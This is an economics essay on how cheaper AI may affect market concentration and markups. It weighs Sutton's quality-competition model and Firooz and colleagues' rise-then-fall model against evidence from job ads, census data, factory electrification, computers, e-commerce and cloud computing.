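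Sutton's own model also includes a set-up cost that doesn't improve quality, so the result is exact only for very large markets. Ford and Stern work through an example with β equal to 2. While the market is small, firms pay only the set-up cost, and their number grows with the market, as in the free-entry formula. Once there are just over three firms, spending on quality becomes worthwhile, and the number falls slowly towards 2.6 as the market grows further. Cutting all the costs in this model to a quarter has the same effect as making the market four times as large. So in a small market, cheaper AI could bring in more firms, but only until they start competing on quality. Customers still benefit in Ford and Stern's simulation, because quality improves faster than prices rise.

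Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Concentration could fall to low levels in large markets where advertising mattered little, as with salt and sugar, but a few firms kept large shares even in the biggest countries where it mattered a lot, as with soft drinks and breakfast cereals. Concentration among American supermarkets also stays well above zero however large the local market is. These findings support a minimum level of concentration, but not a precise forecast such as 3.7 firms. Sutton describes the later research in *Market Structure* (2007) as a "bounds approach".

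The minimum can also be quite low. A β of 10 leaves room for about 7 firms and a β of 20 for about 12, because firms stop spending sooner when costs rise more steeply. Li and colleagues find that near-perfect accuracy with AI can cost many times more than good accuracy, so β may be high in markets where quality means accuracy of this kind. AI could also change β itself, which would affect the number of firms more than a general fall in costs.

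Customers also have to agree on what makes a product better and be willing to switch to get it. Excellent software for divorce lawyers may be useless to a patent lawyer, so two firms can each do well without outspending the other. In a related model of firms that compete by advertising, the number of firms stays limited in a large market only if a firm that spends twice as much as a rival sells more than twice as much.

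The spending race also requires that a firm can pay for higher quality once and sell it to every customer. Accountants can improve their service by spending more time on each client, but the cost of that time rises with the number of clients, so a large firm has no particular advantage. That may be one reason why there are so many small accountancy firms. AI could change this by replacing some of the accountant's hours with software. The best software would cost a lot to develop but little to provide to each additional client, so accountancy could come to resemble the market with three firms.

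Sutton's model implies a limit on the number of firms but doesn't determine which firms they are. Incumbents have an advantage because they have already paid for much of their quality, but they can lose that advantage when the product changes, as the leading makers of chip-printing equipment did.

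## The case that concentration first rises and then falls

In the parcel example, the large firm's cost advantage shrank from 3.8 cents a parcel to about 2 cents once the AI system was cheap enough for the small firm to use too. Firooz and colleagues build a similar idea into a model of a whole economy, and their forecast that American concentration will now fall depends on it. Their August 2026 paper is labeled "Incomplete draft".

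### Who adopts AI, and when

Firms in the model differ in productivity. A firm that is 10 percent more productive than average has costs about 9 percent lower. With the paper's values for how customers respond to prices, it charges about 7 percent less and sells roughly 65 percent more.

Any firm can use AI if it pays a fixed cost, which stands for expenses such as reorganising work and training staff. It then buys AI, hires people who can run it, and needs fewer other workers for each unit it makes. A firm that is 10 percent more productive than another pays a 10 percent higher fixed cost but has 65 percent more sales to spread it over. Adoption is therefore profitable only above a certain level of productivity, and the largest firms adopt first.

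When AI gets cheaper, the firms already using it cut their costs further and take sales from everyone else. Adoption also becomes profitable for some smaller firms, which then win sales back. The balance between these effects changes as AI spreads. Suppose a market has one large firm with 30 percent of sales, three medium firms with 10 percent each and forty small firms with 1 percent each. Customers divide their spending in proportion to each firm's appeal, which starts out equal to its share. Using AI lets a firm charge less, which multiplies its appeal, and the multiplier grows as AI gets cheaper.

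| Price of AI | Firms using AI | Appeal multiplied by | Large firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI yet | None | – | 30 percent |
| Very high | The large firm | 1.5 | 39 percent |
| High | The large firm | 2 | 46 percent |
| Lower | Large and medium firms | 2.5 | 39 percent |
| Low | All firms | 3 | 30 percent |

The large firm ends up in the same position it started in. Roughly the same happens in the paper's basic model, because AI cuts every user's cost per unit by the same percentage. Once all firms use it, their relative costs return to their pre-AI levels. The model can therefore explain how incumbents lose the extra lead that AI gave them, but not why they would lose the lead they already had.

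In a separate version of the model, firms' own data improve their AI, which favours large firms, but concentration still rises and then falls.

Concentration in the model is the share of sales that goes to the largest tenth of firms, and it peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. This definition helps explain the 15 percent figure, because each new user adds to the largest tenth's sales as long as all the users belong to that group. Later users come from outside the group and take sales away from it. By the same reasoning, the share of the largest 1 percent, which also rises and falls in the model, should peak earlier.

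### Why markups can keep rising

In the model, larger firms have less price-sensitive customers. An average firm that raises its price by 1 percent loses 7.2 percent of its sales, so its markup is 7.2/6.2, or 1.16. A firm four times as large loses 5.2 percent, so its markup is 1.24. When a firm's costs fall, it sells more, its customers become less price-sensitive, and it keeps part of the saving. That is why the firm with costs 9 percent lower charged only 7 percent less.

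The effect on the average markup depends on why AI spreads. If the price of AI falls, every user's costs fall, and the average markup keeps rising even after the largest firms begin to lose market share. If the fixed cost of adoption falls instead, perhaps because AI becomes easier to connect to existing software, costs barely change for firms already using AI. The new users are smaller firms with lower markups, and as they gain sales, the average markup eventually falls too.

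The price of AI has fallen, with an OECD index for language models dropping by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. But adoption has also become easier because general AI models can now do many tasks without further training. It is therefore hard to say which version of the economic model fits the present better.

American consumer goods show that concentration and markups can move in opposite directions in real markets as well as in models. Typical concentration fell between 1994 and 2019 in the narrow markets that Benkard and colleagues built from a consumer survey. Döpper, MacKay and colleagues (2022), in *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, used prices and quantities sold to estimate markups for more than 100 kinds of product, such as cereal and shampoo. They found that average markups rose by about 30 percent between 2006 and 2019. Costs fell over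 those years, but inflation-adjusted prices ended about 2 percent higher.

Falling costs were only part of the reason markups rose. Shoppers also became about 30 percent less sensitive to price, used half as many coupons and spent less time shopping. AI assistants that compare prices for shoppers could have the opposite effect. Other industries passed on more of their savings. Döpper and colleagues cite research on cement, where new technology cut costs between 1974 and 2016 but markups rose only modestly. They also cite research on cars, where costs fell a great deal between 1980 and 2018 but competition brought markups down.

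AI can also raise markups by helping a firm set prices. *The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI for pricing, and that adopters' sales and markups grew faster than other firms'. In their explanation, a firm uses AI to learn how much its customers will pay. It can then charge more even if AI doesn't change its costs, an effect that the model of concentration leaves out.

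Firooz and colleagues use their model to ask whether governments should encourage AI use. Firms with market power price above cost, so they sell less than would be best for society. A subsidy of about 3 percent of revenue leads AI users to sell more and draws in smaller users. The average markup rises, the largest tenth of firms lose share, and people are better off by the equivalent of 0.35 percent more consumption. Larger subsidies do less good. A tax on AI users at first increases concentration. The model has a single representative household that receives all the profits, so a higher markup returns to the same people who pay it. Actual customers may own few shares, and the subsidy would be less attractive to them.

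### What job advertisements reveal

To test the theory, Firooz and colleagues used online job ads as a sign of which firms were adopting AI. The share of American job ads that ask for AI skills rose from about 0.5 percent in 2010 to more than 2.5 percent in 2025. They compared industries within the same broad sector to see whether those with a larger rise in AI job ads also became more concentrated. The table shows the extra change in concentration that went with a rise in AI job ads one standard deviation larger, a typical gap between an industry and the average.

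| | 2010–2018 (88 industries) | 2019–2025 (86 industries) |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +8 percentage points | +0.1 percentage points |
| HHI | +30 percent | +0.6 percent |
| Markup | +5 percent | +4 percent |

In the first period, industries that hired more for AI became considerably more concentrated. In the second, the link between AI hiring and concentration nearly disappeared, although the link with markups remained. Allowing for sampling error, the later estimate for the top firm's share lies between about −3 and +3 points, so the change from the first period is unlikely to be due to chance.

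These are correlations, as the paper acknowledges, and a link of about zero gives the model only limited support. In the model, more AI should go with higher concentration before the peak and lower concentration after it. A link of about zero would fit an economy at the peak, but the United States was probably below the 15 percent mark for most of 2019 to 2025. If so, AI-heavy industries should have kept concentrating. The model could still hold if industries such as software passed their own peaks early and offset rising concentration elsewhere, but the regressions do not test this.

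Alternatively, job ads may have become a worse guide to AI use. Firms that wanted AI in 2015 usually had to hire specialists, but now they can buy a subscription. The search terms may also produce false matches. Firooz and colleagues asked ChatGPT for words that would identify jobs needing generative AI skills, and the list includes "PPO", which is a training method but also a common type of American health insurance, and "transformers", which are a type of AI model but also equipment that electricians repair. AI ads make up a small share of all ads, so false matches can't be very common, but they could still obscure differences between industries.

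The sales figures come from Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts. If unlisted firms took a tenth of every listed firm's sales, each listed firm's share of their combined sales would stay the same, and the data would show no fall in concentration. The regressions could therefore miss the change the model predicts. *A note on industry concentration measurement* (Decker and Williams, 2023), written for the Federal Reserve Board, compares such data with the official figures for whole industries and finds correlations generally below 0.2, with changes over time matching no better. In about 70 percent of narrowly defined industries, Compustat had four firms or fewer. Firooz and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out industries with fewer than five listed firms, which removes about half of the industries.

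When they put those industries back, the link with concentration in 2019–2025 is still about zero, but the link with markups in 2010–2018 disappears. This weakens, for the earlier years, their argument that markups rose with AI throughout the period because AI was getting cheaper rather than easier to adopt.

The measure of markups has its own weakness because it compares a firm's sales with its "cost of goods sold", the accounting category for direct costs of production. If a company replaces support staff, whose pay it records as a direct cost, with AI that its research engineers maintain, its measured markup rises even if its prices and total costs stay the same. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, re-examined the well-known estimate that the average American markup had reached 1.61, and found that 27 percent of the available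 records had been left out without disclosure. With those records restored and finance excluded, the markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016. They excluded finance because the accounts count interest income as sales but usually leave interest payments out of direct costs. The method gives the mortgage company Fannie Mae a markup of 267 percent in 2011 and 2,130 percent in 2016. Comparing industries within the same sector, as the AI regressions do, removes some of these accounting differences but not the shifts in recorded costs that AI itself causes.

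### Whether the United States has passed the peak

Firooz and colleagues' forecast of falling concentration relies on a small gap between the AI adoption rate in a Census Bureau survey and the rate at which concentration peaks in their model. They set the model's parameters to match several facts, including the survey's findings that about 18 percent of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. The fitted model gives 15.2 percent and 33.8 percent, so its version of today's economy is almost exactly at the peak, where a little more AI barely changes concentration. To place the country past the peak, they have to use the survey's adoption rate instead of the model's.

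The survey's figure for AI use also depends on the question. Until September 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and even among the largest firms only about 13 percent did, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). In November it began asking about AI in any business function. The figure for all firms was then 17.3 percent, and it had reached 24.6 percent by late September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026.

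All the recent figures now put the United States above 15 percent, so the forecast is more plausible than when the bureau first changed its question. But a firm may answer yes to the survey because one employee drafts emails with a chatbot, whereas an adopter in the model has reorganised its production and hired skilled staff.

In the model, every firm above the threshold uses AI and no firm below it does, but real adoption is less clear-cut. Willison's chart, updated in October 2026, shows 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees using AI, and 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. The model can match AI users' share of employment only because its firms are fairly similar in size. Under its parameters, before anyone uses AI, a firm at the edge of the top 1 percent produces only about three times as much as the median firm, and real industries are far more unequal. Where the leaders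 hold most of the market, they gain more from cheaper AI and lose less when small firms adopt it, so concentration would probably peak later than 15 percent.

The paper also uses "entry" in an unusual way, to mean that an existing smaller firm starts to use AI. The set of firms that make goods is fixed, with no start-ups or closures, so the model cannot capture the free-entry argument, in which lower fixed costs make room for more firms. New firms could bring concentration down sooner. But if firms that adopt AI late go out of business, the leaders could keep some of the sales they lose in the model.

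The model assumes many similar AI developers, each charging 1.5 times its costs, with new ones entering until profits just cover the expense of setting up. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, instead study how AI suppliers with market power affect prices, industry structure and wages among the firms that buy AI. A few powerful suppliers could keep prices high enough to stop small firms from adopting AI, which would leave an economy on the rising side of the curve. They could also give discounts to their largest customers. The OECD finds that sales tend to be more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated, although this is only a correlation.

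### What would confirm or refute the predicted fall

The best official figures on concentration come from the Economic Census, which covers both listed and unlisted firms. The most recent are for 2022, before many firms had used generative AI. *Still Insignificant* (2025), published by ITIF, a think tank that argues against stricter antitrust enforcement, compares them with the 2017 figures for 889 industries. The average share of the four largest firms rose from 34.3 to 34.6 percent, and about half the industries became more concentrated, so there was no clear trend for AI to reverse.

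A fall in that average after 2022 would not confirm the model, because imports, mergers and online shopping also change concentration. If the model is right, leaders should lose the most share in industries where AI has spread furthest among smaller firms, and the smaller firms that use AI should gain it. The prediction is wrong if leaders keep gaining share where most firms already use AI, or if small firms that use AI grow no faster than small firms that don't. Markups would not have to fall to confirm the prediction, since they can rise in the model.

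The next Economic Census will cover 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Budget Request for the Census Bureau* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau released the concentration tables for 2022 in April 2025, according to its *New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available* (2025), and a similar delay would put the next ones in spring 2030. The bureau could test part of the prediction sooner by linking firms' answers about AI to their later sales.

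## What electricity and computers did to large firms

The next official figures on concentration may not appear before 2030, but economists can already study two earlier technologies that spread through most industries. Electric motors became standard in American factories between about 1900 and 1930, and computers spread through businesses from the 1970s. If cheap general-purpose technology favours newcomers, both should have led to more firms, or at least new market leaders.

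### Why electric motors suited small factories

A typical factory of the 1890s had one large steam engine. It turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The engine had to keep the shaft turning even if only one lathe was in use. Machines had to stand along the shaft, so half-finished goods often travelled back and forth across the building. A workshop with five machines still needed an engine, a boiler and someone to look after them.

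Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how factories replaced steam engines and shafts with electric motors that each drove a single machine. Many did it in steps. Around 1900, textile mills often replaced the steam engine with one electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger gain came later, when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) cites estimates that energy made up 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, while moving materials took more than 20 percent of the average factory's wages. Cheaper energy could therefore save much less than a better layout.

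Small factories also gained because they no longer needed a steam engine. In the United States in 1874, a 50-horsepower steam engine cost its owner about as much each year, before coal, as three or four unskilled workers. In Britain around 1925, a motor of the same power that ran on purchased electricity cost little more than one worker's weekly pay, before electricity (Reichardt 2024, *Scale-Biased Technical Change and Inequality*). Part of that gap reflects fifty years of progress. Motors also came in smaller sizes. In 1910 the average American steam engine had 93 horsepower and the average electric motor 8.5.

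Some factories generated their own electricity with steam engines. This power was cheaper per unit than purchased electricity, but the factory had to pay for the engine. The fixed cost of using electric motors was therefore high for factories that generated their own power and low for those that bought it.

In a 2025 version of the paper, Reichardt uses this difference to test whether fixed costs determine the size of factories, by comparing how the same industries developed in different states between 1850 and 1950. Steam power was cheap in states with coal, and factories could buy cheap hydroelectric power in states with suitable rivers. A 1 percent increase in steam capacity made the average factory 1.1 percent larger, while a 1 percent increase in electric capacity made it 0.4 percent smaller. Rivers made no difference to factory size before 1900, and neither resource mattered in industries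 that used little power, so other differences between the states are unlikely to explain the results.

Size here means the number of workers, so a factory that replaced workers with motors would also look smaller. But average profits fell relative to wages by a similar amount, which is better explained by businesses shrinking than by labour-saving alone.

### More small firms in some industries, fewer firms in others

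The average factory can shrink without sales spreading across more companies, because one company can own many factories. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) studied the number of firms in 142 manufacturing industries across large American cities from 1890 to 1940. They compared industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, in counties near hydroelectric plants and farther away. Electricity increased the number of firms where the average firm had been small in 1890 and reduced it where the average firm had been large.

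Fiszbein and colleagues argue that large firms could keep part of their savings as profit, as in the model of AI and markups. Small competitors had to pass their savings on to customers, so they sold more and hired more people. The data on local industries don't include prices, so the researchers infer this from firm size and from the modest growth in output where firms were large.

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses US tax statistics to show that the largest 1 percent of corporations held about 70 percent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 percent in the 2010s. Until the 1970s, the rise was strongest in manufacturing and mining. So the largest manufacturers kept growing relative to the rest for decades after almost any workshop could buy cheap power. Electricity had removed one fixed cost, but firms still had to pay for things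 like research and national advertising. The asset figures are national, though, and local concentration can fall while national concentration rises, as the earlier example of hardware stores showed.

### Why the gains took decades

Electricity supplied less than 10 percent of the power in American factories in 1900 and almost 80 percent in 1930. Productivity growth picked up only after about 1915. The economic historian Paul David used this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. Factory owners who had working steam engines and buildings designed around shafts had little reason to scrap them, and engineers needed time to learn to design a factory around wires.

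The delay matters for competition because a newcomer has no old engine to write off. Damron's records of North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926 support part of David's explanation. Water-powered factories, whose owners had already paid for dams and wheels, electrified less often than steam-powered ones. But corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or sole owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. In this respect the cost of switching favoured the larger kind of business.

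Fiszbein and colleagues disagree with David about what caused the delay. Within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, industries that needed a lot of power were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920 their productivity had grown about 11 percent more than that of industries that needed little. When they ignored location and compared industries across the country, the gains did not appear until 1930, which roughly fits David's account. They conclude that factories reorganised quickly once they had cheap power, but most had to wait for it because early power lines could not carry electricity far.

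### What the stock market recorded

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, offer the best-known evidence that new technologies favour new firms. For each year from 1885 to 2003, they calculated the share of the American stock market's value that came from newly listed companies. This share rose sharply between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977, roughly matching the electric and computer eras.

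Old firms also invest in such periods, so Jovanovic and Rousseau divided the newcomers' share by new investment as a share of all the country's capital. During electrification this ratio was usually above 1, and in 1896 it was 6.7. They interpret this as a sign that electricity favoured firms with no old equipment to replace. In the computer era the ratio stayed below 1 for most of the period, though it rose quickly towards the end.

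The measure has two weaknesses. The stock market was small in the 1890s, so a few new listings could make up a large part of it. A newly listed company is also not always new. Procter & Gamble, founded in 1837, counts as an entrant in 1929.

Mergers add to the second problem. Around 1900, American manufacturers combined into giant companies at a rate never seen before. U.S. Steel absorbed several existing steelmakers in 1901. When such a company listed its shares, it could count as a newcomer even though its purpose was to end competition among existing firms. Electricity also explains the merger wave poorly, because most factories still ran on steam or water at the time. Fiszbein and colleagues side with historians who attribute the size of companies in this period more to collusion than to technology.

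Among 15 manufacturing industries, Jovanovic and Rousseau found only a weak link between electrification and new listings, which could easily be chance. The same was true of computers. A stronger link would be expected if the technologies themselves had brought in the new firms. The shares of small companies also did not gain on those of large ones faster in the two eras than at other times.

The evidence that leaders changed is stronger. The average age of the most valuable companies usually rises over time, but it stayed flat or fell during much of both eras because younger companies were replacing older ones. General Motors, founded in 1908, made up more than 4 percent of the stock market's value by 1931. AT&T, founded in 1885 to build long-distance telephone lines, made up 4.6 percent in 1928. These newcomers became the next incumbents rather than splitting their markets among many firms.

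Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *Two Technological Revolutions*, found that companies that listed in the electric era created more lasting value than those that listed in the computer era. One reason they give is that computer prices fell much faster, so each generation of new firms soon faced rivals with cheaper equipment. The price of AI is also falling quickly, which may threaten recent start-ups more than firms with loyal customers.

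### Computers and superstar firms

Concentration rose during the computer era as well. Between the late 1990s and 2012, the four largest firms' share of sales in a typical American manufacturing industry rose from about 40.5 to 43.5 percent, while their share of employment barely changed. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020), the source of these figures, argues that sales have shifted towards the most productive firms in each industry. These firms have high markups, and a smaller share of their revenue goes to workers. In this account, concentration need not mean weaker competition, because customers who can compare sellers more easily may buy more from the best ones.

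The economist James Bessen put more weight on software that firms build for themselves. In *Information Technology and Industry Concentration* (2020), he found that investment in this software was strongly linked to rising concentration and could account for most of the increase. The four largest firms in an industry gained the most. A large retailer, for example, can write software that tracks every item from the factory to the shelf. Writing it costs about the same for 50 stores as for 5,000, and the retailer has no reason to sell it to rivals.

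*Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo 2023, journal version 2026) builds this kind of fixed cost into a model of automation. It starts from a puzzle about the labour share, the part of the value a firm adds that goes to its workers. From 1982 to 2012 the labour share fell by 20 percentage points in American manufacturing as a whole, but over roughly the same period it rose from 71 to 74 percent at the median firm. If cheaper machines had replaced workers everywhere, the median firm's labour share should have fallen too.

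As in the parcel example, each task a firm automates has its own fixed cost. For a carmaker that wants robots to weld, that cost includes hiring engineers to rearrange the plant and write the programs. When equipment gets cheaper, large firms automate more tasks, and their labour share falls. Smaller firms keep their workers and pay less for the equipment they already use.

For example, suppose a small bakery spends $80 a day on wages and $20 on its oven. If the oven's cost halves, the bakery still needs the same bakers, and wages rise from 80 to 89 percent of these costs. At a large bakery company that uses the cheaper equipment to replace bakers, wages become a smaller share of costs. Because the large company has most of the sales, the industry's labour share falls even though the typical bakery's rises.

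Larger firms automate more, which fits the model. Among American firms surveyed about 2016 to 2018, the largest 1 percent in an industry were 1.7 times as likely to use automation technologies as firms a little above the middle in size, and three times as likely to use robots. At the largest listed manufacturers, a 1 percent increase in capital raised output by about 0.11 percent before 1980 and by 0.31 percent after 2000, which suggests that they had come to rely more on machines.

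Hubmer and Restrepo then ask how much of the rise in concentration from 1982 to 2012 came from cheaper capital, whose quality-adjusted price fell by about two-thirds. They also consider whether firms became able to reach more customers, which helps the most productive ones.

| | Manufacturing | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in labour share | 20 points | 12 points |
| Main cause of that fall | Cheaper capital | Cheaper capital |
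| Main cause of rising concentration | Cheaper capital | Access to more customers |

In manufacturing, cheaper capital accounts for between three-quarters and almost all of the rise in concentration, depending on the version of the model. In retail, access to more customers accounts for about 90 percent. The calculation assumes that these two causes explain the trends and works out how large each must have been, so it can't rule out mergers or weak antitrust enforcement. But an earlier draft by Hubmer and Restrepo cites separate research that found no increase in manufacturing markups, which makes weaker competition a less likely explanation there.

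*Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Firooz, Liu and Wang, 2023) provides a more direct test by estimating how industrial robots affected concentration in American manufacturing. Industries might buy robots because their leaders are already growing, so the researchers predicted each industry's robot use from earlier use in five European countries, where robots spread sooner. In industries where robot use was one standard deviation higher, the largest 1 percent of firms had a share of sales about 10 percentage points higher, but their share of workers was nearly the same.

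The price of robots, adjusted for inflation, fell by about 40 percent in two decades. According to the researchers' model, this explains about 49 percent of the rise in manufacturing concentration. That figure can't be added to Hubmer and Restrepo's, because the cheaper capital in their estimate includes robots. In the model, concentration also falls if robots become cheap enough for medium-sized firms, but that fall has not yet happened in practice. Firooz and Liu later predicted the same pattern for AI.

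### Buying by the unit or building your own

Purchased electricity reduced the size of the average factory, while steam engines, custom software and robots helped large firms. The deciding factor seems to be how much each user has to spend before the technology does anything useful. Being able to buy a technology from someone else does not guarantee that it helps small firms. Manufacturers buy robots from outside suppliers, but Hubmer and Restrepo note that fitting robots into a plant costs far more than the robots themselves.

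A firm that pays for generative AI by subscription or by the request is much like a workshop that bought electricity. The supplier pays for the data centres, and a designer who needs ten images pays for ten. Buying AI this way also removes the delay that Fiszbein and colleagues emphasise, because a small firm far from any data centre gets the same model on the same day as a bank in New York.

An insurer that connects AI to its claims system is more like the carmaker with robots, because it pays much of the cost upfront. So AI probably favours small firms in work that one person can do with a general model, such as drafting, design or research, and large firms in work where AI has to run inside a firm's own systems thousands of times a day.

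AI could also reduce the fixed costs themselves. If it makes software cheaper to write, a chain of 50 stores might afford the kind of stock system that only the largest retailers used to build. Electric motors and robots could not reduce the fixed costs of their own adoption in this way. Firms had to rearrange the factory around a motor themselves, for example. But the largest retailers could spend as much as before on a better system, as firms do in Sutton's model, leaving the smaller chain still behind.

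Even in the most favourable precedent, cheap electricity increased the number of firms only in industries where firms were already small. If AI follows the same pattern, accountants and graphic designers will face new competitors sooner than banks or airlines, which may keep most of their savings from AI as profit.

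## What the internet and cloud computing did to large firms

Workshops gained from electricity once they could buy power by the unit instead of running an engine. The internet and cloud computing offered small firms a similar benefit. From the mid-1990s, a shop could sell to customers across a country without opening a second branch. From 2006, a software company could use cloud computing to rent computers by the hour over the internet. Firms now buy generative AI in much the same way, often from the same suppliers, so the internet and cloud computing are its closest precedents.

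### Online comparison and small sellers

Suppose a shop near a customer's home sells a book for $25, and a shop across town sells it for $22. If crossing town takes an hour and she values that hour at $10, she buys the $25 copy. If she can find the cheaper copy online in a minute, the local shop loses the sale.

*E-Commerce and the Market Structure of Retail Industries* (Goldmanis, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2010) models a market in which customers differ in how hard they find it to search and sellers differ in their supply costs. The model predicts that when e-commerce makes searching easier, sales move from high-cost sellers to low-cost ones. The paper tests this on American travel agencies, bookshops and new car dealers. In all three industries, market share shifted from small sellers to large ones, as predicted.

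The internet could hurt a small seller even if its own customers never went online. American airlines began cutting travel agents' commissions in 1995 and stopped paying most of them in 2002, by which time passengers could book directly. The smallest bookshops would probably have lost sales even without the internet, because chains such as Barnes & Noble and Borders were opening very large stores throughout the 1990s.

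These results suggest that AI search tools will help newcomers by making them easier to find only if they have better offers than their competitors, because customers will also be able to compare sellers more easily. An accountant who works from home and charges half the usual fee could gain a lot from an AI assistant that compares accountants. A small bookshop that pays more for its stock than a chain does would lose customers faster.

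### The dot-com boom and its survivors

Thousands of online companies started in the late 1990s and competed with the old chains for the small shops' customers. A website cost far less than a chain of shops, but firms competing for the same customers soon spent the savings on advertising and delivery, much as firms do in Sutton's model. Pets.com, which sold pet supplies, bought a Super Bowl advertisement in January 2000 and announced in November that it was closing. Webvan, an online grocer, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on automated warehouses and delivery, and went bankrupt in 2001.

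The economist Steven Klepper found the same sequence of mass entry and mass failure in much older industries. The United States had more than 250 carmakers around 1909 and fewer than ten by 1941. Klepper's explanation starts, like the parcel example, with a large firm's ability to spread a fixed cost over more units. The larger carmaker therefore invests in improving its production, cuts its price and grows, which makes the next improvement worth even more. Eventually the price is too low to attract newcomers, and the smallest firms leave.

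The dot-com shakeout fits this account only in part. It took about two years, compared with three decades for cars, and many companies closed because investors stopped covering their losses. The Nasdaq index, which included most internet companies, fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. In Klepper's explanation, firms that enter early and grow first also have an advantage, but Google started in 1998, when AltaVista and Yahoo already had the users, and overtook both with better search results.

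Amazon opened as an online bookshop in 1995. It lost more than 90 percent of its stock market value in the dot-com crash, but it survived and kept spreading the cost of its software and warehouses over more sales. Borders had Amazon run its online shop from 2001 to 2008 and went out of business in 2011. Barnes & Noble, which opened its own site in 1997, still sells books.

Some of the newcomers came from large companies in other markets. Microsoft, already one of the world's most valuable firms, launched the travel site Expedia in 1996.

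### Renting servers instead of buying them

A company launching a website in 1999 had to buy servers, networking equipment and database software before it had any visitors. It also had to buy enough to cope if the site became popular, although most sites never did. Amazon had built such systems for its own shop, and in 2006 it began renting them out as Amazon Web Services (AWS). A new firm could now pay for only the capacity it used and add more as its users increased.

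Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, studied how cloud computing affected the financing of American start-ups. According to a 2017 summary of their research, getting a first software product to customers could cost millions of dollars before 2006. Renting servers let a company find out whether anyone wanted its product before it paid for the equipment to serve all its customers. Renting did not make computing cheaper in the long run, because Amazon's price includes a profit. Dropbox, a file storage company founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved them to its own to save money.

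An invented example shows why this matters to investors. Suppose a start-up has a 2 percent chance of becoming worth $100 million, and building it takes $5 million. With rented servers, the founders can spend the first $500,000 on a trial. One trial in ten goes well, and one in five of those companies succeeds. An investor who backs 100 start-ups then faces these figures:

| | Buying servers | Renting servers |
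|---|---|---|
| First payment to each start-up | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Start-ups that receive another $4.5 million | None need it | 10 |
| Total spent | $500 million | $95 million |
| Value of the two that succeed | $200 million | $200 million |

Start-ups that were a terrible investment become a good one, although the two successful companies still cost $5 million each to build.

Ewens and his co-authors found this pattern in a difference-in-differences study. They compared changes among start-ups in fields that depend on being online, such as social networks, online retail and subscription software, with changes among less affected start-ups. After 2006, first funding rounds in the online fields shrank by 20 percent on average relative to those of other start-ups. Venture capitalists nearly doubled the number of first investments they made each year in these fields, without a matching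 rise in second investments. They also took fewer board seats and backed younger, less experienced founders. The same investors behaved differently in the affected fields than in others, so new kinds of investor do not fully explain the change.

The new start-ups failed more often, but those that raised a second round had gained nearly 20 percent more in value since the first than comparable start-ups in other fields. This suggests that the new start-ups were not simply worse companies that no one would have funded before. Ewens and colleagues conclude that investors were funding more start-ups with a small chance of a very large success.

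The most important result for established firms may be that start-ups that survived for three years or more had raised as much money in total as similar start-ups had before the cloud. The cloud made it cheaper to try to challenge an incumbent, but growing large enough to threaten one cost about the same. Investors also moved towards businesses they could judge with a cheap early trial, such as phone apps, and put a smaller share of their money into complex technologies, such as new kinds of battery, where a trial costs more and reveals less.

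### Who benefits from renting

Firms outside the technology industry also gained from renting computing. In *Economies Before Scale*, Jin and McElheran (2025) used confidential Census Bureau records to follow more than 26,000 American factories a year from 2006 to 2014. They compared spending on outside computing services, including the cloud, with spending on computers and software that the factories owned.

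Rented computing raised productivity most in a factory's first five years, and the benefit then declined quickly as the factory aged. Renting also improved young factories' chances of survival. Owned equipment made young factories more productive if they survived, but it made survival less likely. A factory that has bought its own system cannot get the money back if orders don't come. The gains from renting appeared only after 2009, about when cloud services became good enough for ordinary businesses, which suggests the cloud was responsible.

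Jin and McElheran found that new factories of existing companies also gained from renting computing services, but only when the factory was in an industry new to the company. Their tests suggest that renting helps more because it limits losses when demand is uncertain than because the business is small or short of money. An established firm that enters a new market can therefore use the cloud to experiment, as a start-up does.

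The cloud may also help young companies grow. In Britain between 2008 and 2015, according to a study summarised by ITIF (2019), young firms that adopted it grew their workforces by 13 percent more a year than similar firms whose broadband was too slow for it. But firms differed in how well they used the cloud. *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* measured how efficiently nearly 100,000 firms used the computers they rented. The average firm's efficiency rose by 33 percent in its first year and levelled off after four years. The firms that started out least efficient learned fastest, so the gaps between firms narrowed with experience.

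### Cheaper computing and easier data

None of this research settles whether cloud computing made markets more or less concentrated. Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026) argue in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?* that the answer depends on what a new technology makes cheaper.

In their model, firms learn from raw data, such as sales records or customers' letters, but only if they have enough AI and computing power to process it. A firm that collects more than it can process does worse, because the useful information gets lost in the rest. Cheaper computing should therefore be most helpful to firms that already have a lot of data. Already processed data should have the opposite effect, because firms that can get it need less computing of their own.

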